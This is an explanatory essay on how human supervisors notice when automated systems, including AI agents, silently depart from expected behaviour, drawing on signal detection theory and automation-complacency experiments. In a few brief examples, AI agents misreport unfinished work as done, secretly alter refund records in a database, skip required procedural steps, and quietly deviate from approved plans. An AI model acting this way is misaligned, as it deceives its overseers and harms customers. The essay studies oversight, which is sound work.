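# How people notice when an automated system departs from what it was expected to do

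## What counts as a deviation, and what does noticing one involve?

Supervising automation means watching a machine that does a job by itself, noticing when it stops doing what it should, and stepping in. Pilots supervise autopilots, and operators supervise the control systems of power stations and chemical plants. Programmers and office workers have recently begun to supervise AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that use software tools to carry out a task in many steps.

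*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) paraphrases a Reddit post about an AI agent that worked through 15 files of computer code and reported the update as done. The user later came across one file that was not up to date. The new function (a named block of code) was there, but the agent had skipped the step of calling it from elsewhere in the code, so it would never run. The account mentions no error message or failed test that could have alerted the user.

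### The supervisor's five functions

In what engineers call supervisory control, a machine carries out a task while a person plans, instructs, monitors and intervenes. The name comes from an analogy with an office supervisor, who gives staff general directives, leaves the detail to them and gets summaries back. A supervisor of machines does much the same through a computer. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, describes five functions that the engineer Thomas Sheridan had identified in all such work. The supervisor plans what the computer should do and when it should stop, then instructs, or teaches, the computer by turning the plan into commands. While the machine runs, the supervisor monitors it and makes small adjustments. The supervisor intervenes by interrupting the automatic operation,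 either to stop a task or to deal with an emergency by hand, and afterwards learns from the episode to plan better. Monitoring and adjusting follow each other with little or no delay, while a lesson may take a long time to reach the next plan.

Noticing a deviation is mainly part of monitoring. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies Sheridan's scheme to AI agents and describes monitoring as the function that detects deviations or failures. Monitoring does not include finding out what went wrong. A version of the scheme on the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) website has six functions, with diagnosis between monitoring and intervening.

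However, the user with the 15 files noticed only after the agent had handed the work back. Baum and colleagues would expect this. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence every hour. If she reviewed each action as it happened, she would lose the time the agent was meant to save her. They conclude that effective supervision of agents has to shift towards planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards. That seems right, but someone who inspects finished work still has to notice that something in it is wrong.

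### Expected execution, and departures from it

To notice a deviation, a supervisor needs a standard to compare the system's behaviour with. Here the standard is expected execution, which is what the supervisor has reason to think the system will do, given its plan, procedure, instructions or past behaviour. A deviation is any departure of the system's actual behaviour from expected execution, whether or not it causes harm. A deviation is silent if no alarm, error message or failed check signals it, as appears to have happened in the case of the 15 files.

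People's expectations of an automated system can come from a plan, a procedure, an instruction or its past behaviour. Many agents write a plan before they start, listing their steps, and the user approves it. A procedure is a standing rule for every case of a kind, such as confirming a customer's choice before changing a booking. An instruction applies to the current task, such as "do not touch the other files". Past behaviour creates expectations that nobody writes down. Mittal and colleagues used a language model to write short scenarios based on real posts. In one, a user is surprised when an assistant says it cannot create calendar events, because the same assistant had booked a meeting the week before.

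The definition does not require harm, so a run can end well and still contain deviations. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examines runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, on a benchmark that scores the final state of a database and the agent's final message. Of 58 runs with a perfect score, 48 (83%) broke at least one procedural rule. In some runs the agent was required to use a calculator tool but did the sum in its text instead, for example writing, correctly, that $248 and $259 make $507. It still skipped a required step, and on a harder sum the shortcut could give a customer a wrong figure. The 83% should not cause too much alarm, though, because an automatic checker counted the violations, and a very common one was the merely formal error of writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message.

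Mittal and colleagues distinguish between departing from a plan and having a bad one. They use "execution deviation" when an agent leaves the expected course, including a plan that it proposed and the user tacitly accepted. They paraphrase one user's complaint as "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else." They use "planning failure" when the plan itself departs from the task or from what the user could reasonably expect. A second user spent a long time reviewing a plan because the agent kept proposing unnecessary parts, such as a new email service where one already existed. If this user had approved the plan, the agent could have followed it exactly, and comparing the work with the plan would not have revealed the fault, which the user could find only by comparing the plan with its purpose.

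Sometimes a supervisor can compare an agent's behavior only with the purpose of the task. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), a test of whether agents meet needs that users leave unsaid, reports agents that turned off a device's background sound to make a recording, made the recording, and left the sound off. They did what the user had asked. Most people would still say that the agents should have turned the sound back on, but a supervisor who holds an agent to such unspoken wishes has a weaker case than one who can point to a plan.

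An agent can also have good reason to change its plan. In another of the composed scenarios, an agent issued refunds through a payment system until the company replaced the access keys and the system began to reject its requests. Carrying on would have been useless, and the sensible change was to stop and tell someone. Instead, the agent edited the refund records directly in the database, so that they showed refunds no customer had received, until the user caught it in a routine audit. A justified change counts as a deviation only if the supervisor isn't told about it, because telling the supervisor changes what they expect. If the change is unannounced, the supervisor has to notice it before anyone can decide whether it was an improvement.

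### The steps of noticing

Noticing a deviation takes several steps, and any of them could have gone wrong in the case of the 15 files.

To notice a deviation, the user must first have an expectation specific enough to be violated. "The agent will update the files" is too vague; the user needs to know, for example, that a particular line should call the new function. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a much-cited paper on industrial control, describes the same difficulty for plant operators. In a batch process, the correct temperature or pressure changes from minute to minute, so the person monitoring it needs special training or displays to know what correct behaviour looks like.

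The user then has to look in the right place. The agent's closing message was itself wrong, so the user could find the gap only by opening the one faulty file. A user who opened three of the 15 files at random would have had a one-in-five chance of opening it. Users often have less to inspect than that. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of failures between people and agents, uses the term "limited visibility" for cases where users cannot tell what an agent is doing, has done or plans to do next. Many agents show a trace, a record of their steps, actions and reasons, but users have few occasions to read it when the agent works in the background.

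People can look at information without noticing what it shows. Plant managers have long made operators keep a written log so that they pay attention to the instruments, but Bainbridge remarks that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The user might likewise scroll through the faulty file, see the function's name, and not notice that it appears only once.

The user must next compare what they perceive with what they expected. This is a separate step, because people can have the evidence in front of them and fail to make the comparison. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, planted faults in the work of a coding agent and watched volunteers check it. In 35 cases a volunteer's own checks produced evidence that exposed the fault, but in five of these the volunteer did not recognise what the evidence meant. One of the planted faults made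 a billing program ignore refunds. A charge followed by an equal refund should leave a balance of zero, but a person who sees a different balance will recognise the error only if they work out what the balance should be.

A user who notices a mismatch must still judge whether it is a deviation. The agent may have left the function unused on purpose, a later step may call it, or the user may have misremembered the plan. Bainbridge doubts that people can judge this well when the machine decides faster than they do and takes more into account. They cannot check in real time whether it is following its rules, so they can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

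Finally, the user has to act by questioning the agent, stopping it, or repairing the file. Some people suspect a fault but let it pass, so noticing it changes nothing. Others notice too late to prevent the damage because, as *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* points out, an agent may return control only after it has begun or finished something consequential. From the outside, all these breakdowns look like inaction, so a researcher who records only interventions cannot tell a person who never looked from one who saw the fault and decided it was harmless.

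Researchers on automation use three terms for common ways the process breaks down. Automation complacency means monitoring automation less than the situation calls for, so that the supervisor misses failures or catches them late. It mainly affects looking. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of seeking or weighing other information, and it mainly affects comparing and judging. The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of understanding and skill that leaves a person who has only been watching a system poorly prepared to take over when it fails. It affects both the start and the end of the process, because the person no longer knows quite what to expect and has lost practice in acting.

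### Reliability, constancy and resemblance

People often call a well-behaved system "consistent", and the word can mean any of three properties that affect noticing in different ways.

Reliability is the share of occasions on which the automation does what its supervisor expects. Constancy describes whether that share stays the same over time. Suppose two agents each complete 95 jobs out of 100 as agreed. The first slips about once in every 20 jobs throughout. The second completes its first 80 jobs without a slip, then fails in five of the last 20. Both are 95% reliable, but only the first is constant, so their users learn from quite different experiences.

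Resemblance is how closely a deviating run looks like expected execution to the person watching. An empty file looks wrong to almost anybody, but a file containing a well-written function that nothing calls looks finished unless the reader checks for the call. Resemblance therefore depends on the observer as well as the machine. Bainbridge describes how automation can create resemblance by itself when a controller compensates for a developing fault, which keeps the readings steady and hides the fault until it is beyond control. (For example, the level in a leaking tank stays constant if the controller keeps opening the inlet valve.) She recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

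These properties can come in any combination. Whether a system fails rarely or often, its failures may be obvious or go unnoticed. A finding that people notice less as a system becomes "more consistent" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which property the researchers changed.

### Measuring detection

Most laboratory studies work with automation failures, occasions on which the automation does not do its assigned job. The experimenter plants the failures and so knows how many there were, which hardly anyone knows in everyday use. This count makes it possible to calculate the simplest measure, the detection rate or hit rate, H, which is the share of deviations that the person notices. The detection rate depends on how much time the person has, so many studies also measure delay, the time from the start of a deviation to when the person reports it. The user with the 15 files eventually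 detected the fault, but that would have been too late if the program had already gone to customers.

H alone can mislead, because a person who reports every event as a deviation scores 100%. The false-alarm rate, F, accounts for this by measuring the share of normal events that the person wrongly reports as deviations.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool of experimental psychology, combines H and F to separate how well people can tell deviations from normal behaviour from how willing they are to report one. The theory treats every event as giving the observer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. The amounts vary, and in the usual version they form two bell curves of equal width, one for normal events and one for deviations, with the curve for deviations lying further up the scale. The observer reports a deviation whenever the evidence passes a cut-off. Sensitivity, written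 d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is about 0.84 and z(0.10) is about −1.28. A d′ of zero means that the person cannot tell deviations from normal events at all. The response criterion, c, gives the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves:

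c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

An observer with a positive c is cautious and wants a lot of evidence before reporting something, while an observer with a negative c reports readily.

Both measures matter, as this invented example shows. Three reviewers each check the same 200 runs of an agent, 20 with a deviation and 180 without.

| Reviewer (invented data) | Deviations noticed | False alarms | H | F | d′ | c |
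|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 of 20 | 18 of 180 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| B | 10 of 20 | 3 of 180 | 0.50 | 0.017 | 2.13 | 1.06 |
| C | 10 of 20 | 18 of 180 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.28 | 0.64 |

B and C have equally poor detection rates. But B tells good runs from bad ones as well as A does, and misses half the deviations only because B requires more evidence before reporting one. B could catch more by reporting on less evidence, but would also raise more false alarms. C would catch fewer additional deviations for the same increase in false alarms, and needs a clearer view of what the agent did or a better idea of what it should have done.

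B's caution may be reasonable. Of A's 34 reports, 18 were false. If only two of the 200 runs had contained a deviation, a reviewer with A's rates could expect to raise about 20 false alarms and find one or two real deviations. As deviations become rarer, a larger share of a supervisor's suspicions turn out to be wrong, and the supervisor is more tempted to keep quiet about the next one.

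## Do people notice less as automation becomes more consistent?

In laboratory experiments, people usually notice a smaller share of failures as automation becomes more consistent, at least when they have other work to do. But automation can seem consistent because it seldom fails or because it fails at a steady rate, and many experiments change both the failure rate and its steadiness at once. A flight simulation from the early 1990s separated reliability from constancy better than most.

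### Constant and alternating reliability

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, a report for the US Navy, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) suspected that people watch automation less closely when its performance never changes, even if that performance is poor, and tested this on 24 adults. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) then published this work with a second experiment in the journal article *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*.

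Each participant had three tasks on one screen. They used a joystick to keep a drifting circle in the centre of a window, switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level, and watched four gauges for temperature and pressure. Software did most of the gauge monitoring for them. The pointer on one of the gauges shifted away from its normal position 16 times in every 10 minutes, at unpredictable moments. Usually the software detected this fault, turned on a red warning light and corrected the fault within four seconds.

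Sometimes the software missed a gauge fault, and these misses were the automation failures that participants had to detect. The green "OK" light stayed on, so only the pointer's position showed that anything was wrong. The participant had 10 seconds to press the key for that gauge before the program reset it.

For half the participants, reliability was constant. Some of them had software that caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5%) in every 10-minute block, and the others had software that caught nine (56.25%). For the remaining participants, reliability alternated between these two levels every 10 minutes. (A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey gives the low level as 52%, but no whole number of malfunctions out of 16 comes to 52%. The 1992 report gives 56.25%, and so does Prinzel (2002), in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, a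 NASA memorandum that describes the 1993 paper.)

Nine and 14 average 11.5 out of 16, or about 72%, so the constant group as a whole and the alternating group had software that was equally reliable on average, and equally many failures to find. The groups differed only in whether reliability changed.

The experiment ran for four 30-minute sessions, divided into 12 blocks. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block, which is unsurprising because nobody had yet seen reliability change. The alternating group detected significantly more failures in each of the next 11 blocks. Its detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low throughout. Overall detection rates were 82% with alternating reliability and 33% with constant reliability, according to Parasuraman and Manzey's review.

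For the last 20 minutes, the researchers turned the software off to simulate a total breakdown, so participants had to find all 16 malfunctions in each block themselves. People who had worked with constant automation did better than before, but not as well as the alternating group.

Parasuraman and colleagues could rule out several mundane explanations for the difference between the groups. The alternating group was no slower to respond, so it was not more accurate because it took longer. Both groups had detected malfunctions well when they practised without automation. They also did equally well at tracking and fuel management during the experiment, so neglecting the gauges did not visibly help the constant group with its other tasks.

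The 33% figure still needs careful interpretation. The researchers told both groups to focus on tracking and fuel management because the software would monitor the gauges, but also said that it was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch whatever it missed. These instructions cannot explain a difference between the groups, but they probably lowered detection in both. The 1992 report also gives no false-alarm rates, so part of the difference might come from a stricter response criterion in the constant group.

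### Remembering deviations afterwards

A companion study in the same report suggests how much people miss when nobody asks them to respond on the spot. Another 24 young adults worked with the same three tasks. In three groups of six, software took over one task completely for 10 minutes at a time, with a different task automated in each group. A fourth group had no automation. The researchers occasionally made the software let the tracking target drift slowly, react late to a malfunction, or switch off a fuel pump too late. They asked participants to note such deviations and report them after the block.

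Participants reported 50% of the deviations in tracking, 40% in monitoring and 25% in fuel management. Parasuraman and colleagues call supervision of tracking and monitoring "adequate", which seems too favorable because participants reported no more than half the deviations in either task.

However, recall after a block is a weak measure of noticing. A person may notice a late pump at minute 3 and forget it by minute 10, or remember it but think it too trivial to mention, and the researcher records a miss either way. The researchers did not question participants after every block because they did not want to encourage them to hunt for deviations. This made the situation more natural but gave participants less reason to keep count. Each percentage comes from six people who watched a different kind of deviation, so the study cannot show whether fuel management was harder to supervise or its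 deviations were harder to see. The researchers claimed only a rough estimate.

### Constancy or reliability?

In the main experiment, people with constant automation did about equally badly whether the software caught 87.5% of malfunctions or 56.25%. The researchers found this somewhat surprising. If people adjusted their watchfulness to the quality of the software, those with the poorer software should have watched more closely and caught more. The finding suggests that constancy matters regardless of reliability, which does not, but only about six people were compared with about six others, and a study that small can easily miss a real difference.

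Other experiments did find an effect of reliability level. May and colleagues reported in 1993 that people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable. Even then, according to a summary in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019), people detected fewer than when they did the task by hand. Bagheri and Jamieson also found an effect in 2004. In two studies reported in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007), people controlled a simulated flight by hand while watching several aircraft displays for failures. As reliability rose, participants trusted the system more and monitored it less well.

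Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2012), in *Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, compared four levels of alarm reliability, with 13 engineering students at each level and another 13 students who had no automation. They used a version of the same flight simulation, but their automation did no more than raise an alarm when a gauge malfunctioned, and the student still had to find and reset the gauge. The alarm failed when a gauge malfunctioned and no alarm appeared. Reliability stayed constant for each student over three 10-minute blocks.

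| Alarm reliability | Alarm failures per student | Share detected by students | Malfunctions that both would miss, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68.75% | 15 | 75% | 8 |
| 75% | 12 | 71% | 7 |
| 87.5% | 6 | 58% | 5 |
| 93.75% | 3 | 51% | 3 |

(The last column is arithmetic from the others and assumes that students acted on every alarm.)

Detection falls with each increase in alarm reliability, but the differences are not statistically significant. That is little evidence that reliability makes no difference, because there were few failures to detect. At the highest level of reliability, 13 students met three failures each and detected 20 of the 39. A few lucky or unlucky glances could have changed that percentage considerably. Researchers who study more reliable automation always have fewer failures to count.

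Data on where the students looked are consistent with this. Students with the least reliable alarms spent more and more of their time looking at the gauges, much as students without alarms did. Those with the two most reliable systems spent relatively little time on the gauges from the start, and this did not increase. Overestimating the alarms does not explain this, because these students underestimated them. When Onnasch and colleagues asked how reliable the system was, students whose alarms worked 93.75% of the time said 87% on average, and those whose alarms worked 87.5% of the time said 80%. So people can miss about half of a system's failures even when they underestimate its reliability.

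The table also shows why automation can still be worth using when people detect a smaller share of its failures. Students with the best alarms missed the largest share of alarm failures, but those alarms failed so rarely that fewer malfunctions got past both the alarm and the student. Onnasch and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 22 studies by Wickens and Dixon (2007), which found that the joint performance of people and automation improved steadily as reliability rose. Below a reliability of about 70%, people did worse with the automation than without it. An employer who wants the fewest total errors would therefore choose the more reliable system. However, the supervisor adds less to that system, which matters most if the few remaining failures are serious.

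People again monitored worse under constant reliability in two replications, one by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in 1997, which Prinzel describes, and one that Prinzel ran with 30 people, most of them student or private pilots with at most 110 hours of flying. Prinzel measured monitoring with A′, a measure related to d′ that accounts for both hits and false alarms and runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect performance. His participants scored 0.86 with alternating reliability and 0.77 with constant reliability. Because false alarms lower A′, a greater readiness to report failures would not by itself have produced the higher score with alternating reliability.

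The difference is also smaller than in the original experiment. Prinzel calculated A′ as the average of the hit rate and the share of normal events correctly left alone, so his participants must have detected at least 71% of failures when reliability alternated and at least 54% when it was constant. One reason they missed fewer failures may be that he told them to give all three tasks equal attention, whereas the original participants were told to concentrate on the two tasks other than monitoring.

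Moreover, the effect appeared in only half of Prinzel's participants. Some weeks earlier, he had asked them how confident they were that they could do a monitoring task. People with low confidence did clearly worse with constant automation, while people with high confidence did well with either kind. The two groups had done equally well on an earlier monitoring test, so a difference in skill is unlikely to explain this. Each group had only 15 people, so the result needs repeating before anyone uses confidence to select supervisors. Still, it suggests that an average can hide a mixture of people who relax and people who do not.

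Both replications have a more basic problem. Neither included constant automation of low reliability, because the original experiment had found that people did equally badly with it. The software caught 87.5% of malfunctions in the constant condition and an average of about 72% in the alternating condition, so people with constant automation met two failures per block instead of an average of four and a half. If reliability level matters, as May and colleagues and Bailey and Scerbo found, it explains some of the apparent effect of constancy in the replications.

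Later accounts sometimes merge the findings on constant reliability and high reliability. Merritt and colleagues write that the early work showed complacency was greatest when reliability was high and constant, although the 1992 report found no difference between high and low reliability. The evidence supports an effect of constancy in the original experiment, where average reliability was equal, and an effect of reliability level in several other experiments. It is much weaker evidence of how large each effect would be without the other.

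### The effect of competing tasks

Participants in these experiments could not watch the gauges all the time, because they also had to attend to a drifting circle and two emptying fuel tanks. Parasuraman and colleagues tested how much this mattered in the second experiment of their 1993 paper, where watching the gauges was the only task. Detection was close to perfect, and it made no difference whether the automation's reliability was constant or alternating. The silent failures that people with constant automation mostly missed in the first experiment were evidently easy enough to see when someone had nothing else to do.

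This result helps explain an earlier experiment that had found no complacency. As Prinzel recounts it, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) asked people to do a simulated air traffic control task for two hours, with or without an automated aid that advised them on resolving potential collisions between aircraft. The aid failed once early in the session and once late. People responded faster to the late failure than to the early one, the opposite of what we would expect if they had grown complacent.

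Parasuraman and his co-authors offered two explanations: the session was too short, and participants had only one task. The first seems unconvincing, since the session lasted two hours and their own effect appeared after about 20 minutes. The single-task explanation fits their second experiment much better. More simply, anyone who noticed the early failure had learned that the aid could fail, and might well have watched it more carefully for the rest of the session.

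Prinzel's experiment also suggests that workload matters. He made the tasks harder at times and let participants hand the tracking task to the automation. Of the participants with low confidence in their monitoring, 87% did so, while none of the highly confident participants did. He reports that the less confident participants monitored the gauges better than the confident ones under these harder conditions, and he thinks this was because handing over the tracking freed their attention. The comparison cannot prove this because participants chose whether to hand over the task, but it agrees with the result for people who had only the gauges to watch.

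Moving the gauges to the centre of the screen did not help in Singh and colleagues' 1997 replication. People with constant automation still missed many failures. The competing tasks apparently interfere with monitoring in some way beyond drawing people's eyes to another part of the display.

### When the automation fails only once

In all the experiments on constancy, the automation failed every few minutes. To get closer to real systems, some researchers let the automation work properly until it failed once. With only one failure per person, researchers cannot calculate a detection rate for each person, so they count how many people noticed the failure.

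Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, compared a simple monitoring task, a complex one done by itself, and the complex one done alongside other tasks. In 30-minute sessions with the simple task or the combined tasks, more people detected a failure in the first 10 minutes than in the last 10. People with only the complex task did equally well in both periods.

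The decline on the simple task shows that people can miss failures when a task is too easy to hold their attention, as well as when other tasks compete for it. Psychologists have treated this decline over time as a problem of vigilance since they studied radar watchers in the 1940s. A complex display may keep people alert if it is all they have to watch.

Bailey and Scerbo also included a single automation failure in their tests, which ran over three sessions. Their participants monitored the system less well as they gained experience with it, and when the displays were more demanding. Participants in the 1996 study did well on the complex task. The difference may be because Bailey and Scerbo's participants were flying by hand at the same time. Complexity probably helps people monitor when they might otherwise be bored, but makes monitoring harder when they are already busy.

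The authors conclude that "realistic levels of system reliability severely impaired" people's ability to monitor. Their findings on high reliability combined with longer experience come closest to everyday use, where a supervisor may have seen a system work for months. Performance was already getting worse over three laboratory sessions, which cover only the start of such a history.

De Waard, Van der Hulst and colleagues (1999), in *Driver behavior in an emergency situation in the automated highway system*, put 20 drivers in a simulator where automation controlled the car. In one condition, the system malfunctioned, and the driver had to take over speed control to keep the car from coming within 0.1 metres of another vehicle. Only half the drivers took over. De Waard's later lecture, *Automatisch rijden*, lists the other half under "no response", and the 2010 review adds that about 14% of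 drivers responded too late. On these figures, only about a third responded in time.

Drivers can notice a problem without taking over, so those who did nothing may have been inattentive or may have watched the gap close while waiting for the system to brake. The drivers rated this condition as the riskiest, so at least some of them were aware of the danger, though they gave the ratings after the ride. With 20 participants, the finding that half took over is compatible with a true rate of roughly 30% to 70%, so it is good evidence that failing to respond was common but does not show exactly how common.

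### Systems that fail once in thousands of runs

These findings may not apply to an AI agent or a modern autopilot that fails once in 5,000 runs, because the automation in the experiments failed more often than most people would accept from an office assistant. In the original experiment, even the better software missed one malfunction in eight, so participants had a failure to find every five minutes. The best alarms in the study by Onnasch and colleagues missed one in 16, or one every 10 minutes.

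Researchers cannot easily close this gap. At the pace of these simulations, with 16 malfunctions every 10 minutes, a participant would have to sit at the screen for about 52 hours to encounter one failure of a system that misses one malfunction in 5,000. The experimenter would need hundreds of such failures to estimate a detection rate with any precision. Single-failure experiments avoid the wait by placing the failure within the first session or so, but their participants have seen the system work for less than a day before it fails.

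The percentages therefore cannot be used to predict detection rates outside the laboratory. The 33% in the constant group does not mean that users of a very reliable agent will notice a third of its deviations. The true figure might well be lower, since detection fell with rising reliability in most of these studies, and fell with experience in Bailey and Scerbo's. Frequent failures also give people practice in recognising failures and remind them that failures happen. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could limit performance with automation that was 99% to 100% reliable, but they tested nothing above 87.5%.

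People reviewing an agent's finished work might do better than the participants, who had 10 seconds to catch a wandering pointer while busy with two other tasks and faced no serious consequences if they missed it. Reviewers can often take an hour and have more to lose by missing a fault. But they may also have far more material to read and no fixed set of gauges to look at, so it is not clear who would do better.

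Constancy and reliability are hard to tell apart when failures are this rare. A participant in the 1992 experiment could feel the software getting worse, because the number of failures to catch rose from two to seven within 10 minutes. But if a system's failure rate rises from one run in 5,000 to one in 200, a user who reviews 20 runs a day will probably not notice for some time. Even at the higher rate, there is about a 60% chance that the next 100 runs will have no failures. The system looks constant to this user even though it has become 25 times less reliable.

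## Why does consistent behaviour make deviations easier to miss?

Psychologists have several explanations for why people miss more deviations when a system behaves consistently. Supervisors may shift their attention to other work, or want more evidence before reporting a deviation because deviations are so rare. They may tire or start thinking about something else. They may decide early on that the system works and never revisit that decision. Some look straight at a deviation and do not realise that they need to act. Several of these explanations can apply to the same person, but they predict different results, and a remedy that addresses one may not address another.

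### Attention moves to other tasks

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review attributes automation complacency mainly to how busy people divide their attention. Someone with three tasks cannot watch all of them closely, and the obvious one to neglect is the one software is already doing. If this is right, people should look less at an automated task than at one they do by hand, and miss fewer of its failures when monitoring it is their only task.

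A model by the psychologist Christopher Wickens describes how people choose where to look. In simplified form:

tendency to look somewhere = salience − effort + expectancy + value

Salience is how strongly something stands out, and effort is how hard it is to move the eyes or head towards it. Expectancy is how often the person expects to find something new there, and value is how much that information matters to the task. In the gauge-monitoring experiments, a failure had little salience because the green light stayed on and only a pointer moved. Good software also lowers expectancy, because it leaves few faults to find, and it lowers value if the person assumes the software will handle whatever happens. The drifting circle needed constant correction, so the person was always likely to look at it next.

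The evidence supports both predictions. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) cites several studies in which people looked at the raw information less often when automation was running than when they did the task themselves. In Parasuraman and colleagues' second experiment, people caught nearly all the failures when watching the gauges was their only task.

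Competition for attention does not by itself explain why people did much worse with constant automation than with alternating automation. Both groups had the same tasks and, on average, the same number of failures to find. Wickens's model could explain the difference only if expectancy depended on something besides the average failure rate, such as whether the rate had recently changed. The model also does not easily explain Singh and colleagues' finding that moving the gauges to the centre of the screen did not help, since this should have made them easier to look at.

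### Rare events raise the response criterion

Much of the research on rare events comes from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of trials contained one and 30% when 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Training does not remove the effect, which studies cited in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) found in radiologists and airport screeners.

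Signal detection theory offers a reason: the rarer deviations are, the more evidence an observer should demand before reporting one. The theory expresses the best cut-off as a ratio, β. An observer should report an event only if the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a deviation as from a normal event. If p is the share of events that are deviations, the optimal value is:

β = [(1 − p)/p] × payoff ratio

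The payoff ratio is what the observer gains by judging a normal event correctly instead of raising a false alarm, divided by what the observer gains by catching a deviation instead of missing it. With equal payoffs it is 1. The table shows what an ideal observer with a d′ of 2.56 would then do. (In the bell-curve model, the criterion c is the natural logarithm of β divided by d′, and the detection and false-alarm rates follow from c.)

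| Share of events that are deviations | Optimal β | Deviations reported | Normal events wrongly reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 10% | 9 | 66% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 99 | 30% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 4,999 | 2% | under 0.001% |

This observer can distinguish deviations from normal behaviour equally well in every row and makes the fewest possible errors overall, but the share of deviations it catches falls from nearly all to almost none.

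Equal payoffs are unrealistic for most supervisors, because missing a deviation is usually worse than raising a false alarm. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the optimal β at a prevalence of 1% is back to 1, and the observer should again report 90% of deviations. People may not adjust that far. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) found that when rewards favoured one target and prevalence favoured another, prevalence had the stronger effect on how people searched.

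### What a fall from 82% to 33% could mean

Detection rates alone cannot show whether people demanded more evidence. Take the 82% and 33% from the original experiment on constancy, and suppose that people with alternating reliability, who had the higher rate, wrongly reported 5% of normal events. Their d′ would be z(0.82) − z(0.05), or about 2.6. At least three different changes could then produce the 33%:

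| | H | F | d′ | False alarms in 500 normal events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating reliability (F assumed) | 82% | 5% | 2.6 | 25 |
| Constant reliability, if people saw less clearly | 33% | 5% | 1.2 | 25 |
| Constant reliability, if people demanded more evidence | 33% | 0.1% | 2.6 | 0 or 1 |
| Constant reliability, if people looked only 40% of the time | 33% | 2% | 1.6 | 10 |

The last row follows from the attention explanation. A person who is not looking at a gauge neither notices its failures nor raises false alarms about it, so the detection and false-alarm rates both fall to 40% of their earlier values.

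Recording unnecessary key presses would therefore help to decide between these possibilities. Each participant's two hours at the screen included roughly 500 ten-second stretches with no malfunction, which is enough to distinguish 25 false alarms from 10 or from none. Eye tracking would directly measure how often people looked. Prinzel's A′ takes account of false alarms but cannot decide between the possibilities, because a stricter criterion can lower it with no loss of sensitivity, in this example from about 0.89 to 0.66.

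Research on visual search suggests that the rarity of a target affects both how people search and how readily they report finding it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven methods that Wolfe and colleagues tried for reducing the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. Only one method increased the detection of rare targets, and it also increased false alarms, as would happen if people became more willing to report a target. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, however, reports that many misses happen because people stop searching before they have looked at the target. More than a third of the cancers missed by radiologists were in areas where their eyes never rested.

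Giving up early could explain why people miss rare items when they examine one image and move on to the next, but a person watching gauges has no such stopping point. For displays that keep changing, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) argues instead that rarity raises the threshold an item must pass to get attention.

The rarity of failures can explain why detection falls as reliability rises, but not why it fell when reliability was constant, because failures were equally common in both groups.

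### Vigilance declines and minds wander

People also miss more rare events the longer they watch for them. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it made a larger jump than usual. Detection fell by 10% to 15% in the first half-hour and then more slowly. In most later experiments of this kind, false alarms also fell and sensitivity (d′) hardly changed, so the watchers had mainly become more reluctant to report. Sensitivity tends to fall when events come quickly and the watcher has to compare each one with a standard held in memory.

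People can also miss an event because their minds wander to something unrelated to the task. Gouraud and colleagues cite estimates that range from 24% to 60% of people's time. They also describe a simulator experiment in which pilots' minds wandered more often at higher levels of automation when they were not interacting with the system. The pilots tended to spend their free time thinking about other things rather than planning the rest of the flight.

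Mind wandering may account for part of the low-prevalence effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) measured how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of the rarer targets to mind wandering. If they are right, telling people to report targets on weaker evidence would do little good, because someone whose mind has wandered has not weighed the evidence.

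However, neither tiredness nor boredom explains the effect of constancy, because both groups in that experiment watched for equally long. Changes in the software may have kept the alternating group's minds on the gauges, but in that case the time spent watching would not be the cause. Gouraud and colleagues think that complacency may free attention for unrelated thoughts, or that wandering thoughts may make people complacent. They say researchers do not yet know which comes first.

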